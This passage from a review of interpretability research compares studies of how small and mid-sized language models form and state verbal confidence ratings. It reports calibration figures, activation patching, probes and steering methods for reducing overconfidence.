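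Platt scaling, which Lee and colleagues used for hospital risks, also worked well without changing the network. It cut Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008 and beat both interventions in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues published. Temperature scaling only reached an ECE of 0.302 on PopQA, probably because, as with the hospital risks, it can't lower high ratings below 50%. If it had moved every rating to about 50%, an ECE of 0.30 would again imply an accuracy of about 20%.

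Zhao and colleagues say that they were not trying to beat these methods. The interventions are stronger evidence that the components influence the rating than that changing them would help users. Steering also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, reducing the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068, but ablation barely changed the ECE on NQOpen. These models are all small, and the much larger ones that most people use may not have the same circuits.

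### Confidence that forms before the request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when confidence forms in a larger model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model might compute its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might compute it while answering and retrieve it later.

They could tell these apart because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In their prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the request for a rating came later. Any confidence in the activations at that line break must have formed without the request.

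The researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the stated confidence. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had less effect, and swaps at the next token had no such effect.

They then blocked attention between parts of a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Stopping the final token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. This suggests that confidence passes from the answer to the line break and then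 to the final token. But each block left most ratings unchanged, so this can't be the only route.

These findings are compatible with the circuit in the smaller models. Zhao and colleagues changed activations only at the end of the prompt, which the stored confidence would reach before the model writes a number. Gemma's ratings were also much less overconfident to begin with, with an ECE of 0.12 on trivia questions.

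Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stored confidence is a richer assessment of the answer than its token probabilities. The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10%. However, the additional influences on the rating may be unrelated to correctness. The average token probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71.

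### Does the rating depend on the answer?

*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) reached a nearly opposite conclusion, that stated confidence hardly depends on the answer. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible confidence ratings. Most differences were close to zero, though a minority were much larger. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still gave high ratings.

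This finding conflicts with a test by Kumaran and colleagues, in which Gemma 3's confidence fell from high to the lowest level when they replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The finding also fits the small-model circuit less well than Zhao and colleagues suggest when they cite that circuit as support. Replacing the answer had a large effect on the circuit, whether or not the replacement was correct.

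The findings probably conflict partly because the researchers chose different cases. Seo and colleagues compared answers to ordinary questions, while Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which changing the answer had a large effect. Kumaran and colleagues tested removing answers only where confidence was high. Padding and averaged activations are also different kinds of disruption and may affect a model differently.

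The models differed too. Before any correction, the stated confidence of Seo and colleagues' three models had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.56 on trivia questions, compared with 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. Even an AUROC of 0.71 doesn't prove that confidence depends on the answer, because a model could give lower ratings to harder questions.

Seo and colleagues then trained the models to rate right answers higher than wrong answers to the same trivia questions. Unlike ablation, this clearly improved the ranking of answers.

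| TriviaQA | ECE: before → after | Correctness AUROC: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.562 → 0.770 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.328 → 0.145 | 0.516 → 0.747 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.527 → 0.774 |

The AUROC also rose to between 0.63 and 0.69 on MMLU, which wasn't in the training data. After training, the ratings fell when padding replaced the answer. Seo and colleagues conclude that models are overconfident mainly because they ignore the answer, but their comparison with ConfTuner weakens that argument. ConfTuner trains ratings with a form of the Brier score and doesn't specifically contrast two answers to the same question, yet it had a higher AUROC than their method for Mistral and Gemma on all three test sets. A model can therefore learn more informative ratings without training aimed at this fault.

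### Separate signals for accuracy and confidence

A model's activations can contain information about its accuracy that its confidence ratings don't reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer each question 50 times and recorded how often each model was right. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, to predict that success rate before the model began its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the probe's output and the success rate was 0.80.

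They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be almost perpendicular, so the two signals looked about as unrelated as two random directions.

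However, the result depended on the method and the prompt. Miao and Ungar also calculated each direction by subtracting the average activations for low confidence or accuracy from the average activations for high confidence or accuracy. With this method, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its chances, and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. They attribute the reversal to reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

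Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose how much to steer the model on each question. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike a fixed shift, this method can raise some ratings and lower others, so it could also improve the ranking of answers, but Miao and Ungar don't report AUROC.

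Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence arises because the stated number fails to reflect information already in the model. The probe does not fully support this conclusion. It was trained on known results, like the classifiers trained on hospital records, so it could work even if the model contained no ready-made estimate of its own accuracy. A developer could also show users the probe's number without steering the model to repeat it.

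In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe of its middle layer reached 0.837. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The first attempt used only questions whose most common sampled answer was right, so almost every target was high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509.

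Including the other questions raised it to 0.774, but nearly every rating was now either 5% or 95%. The answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22% of the time, so the ratings had become informative but were still too extreme. Training also lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 57% to 50%.

### Certain in numbers, uncertain in words

How a model expresses confidence may also affect which components it uses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the puzzle rules out the red and white boxes, the pencil must be in the blue one. If it rules out only the white box, the pencil might be in either the red or the blue one.

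On the 300 puzzles without a definite answer, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, for example by writing "is" instead of "might be". That figure excludes 61 replies that listed the possibilities or repeated the clues. When the model could answer "I don't know", it wrongly gave a definite answer 27% of the time. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 for 80% of the puzzles.

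The 80% figure may overstate the problem. The researchers asked the model how confident it was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, without having it answer first. A model could reasonably give a 5 if it was certain that the clues didn't settle the matter, but the researchers counted every such 5 as an error.

The researchers also searched the model's features, which are patterns of activation extracted by another network, for ones that pushed it towards "might" or "is". Switching off only the top 20 uncertainty features reduced the share of correct uncertain answers from 99% to 0%, while switching off the top 20 certainty features had no effect. They therefore describe certainty as the model's default, which the uncertainty features have to override.

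Tripling the strength of those 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 wrongly certain answers in words and 30 of the 82 errors with "I don't know", but only 1 of the 241 errors in numbers. In those 241 cases, the model already gave the rating 5 an average probability of 95%, so a small shift toward the correct rating wouldn't have changed its choice.

Mazzaccara and colleagues did not find a small group of features responsible for certainty, while Zhao and colleagues traced high ratings to a few components. The two studies searched for different things. Mazzaccara and colleagues ranked features by their effect on words such as "is" and "might", and looked only at layers 20 to 29, so they could have missed components that mainly affect numbers. Ranking features by their effect on the scores for the ratings 1 to 5 instead would test whether Qwen3-4B has a separate circuit for numerical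 confidence.
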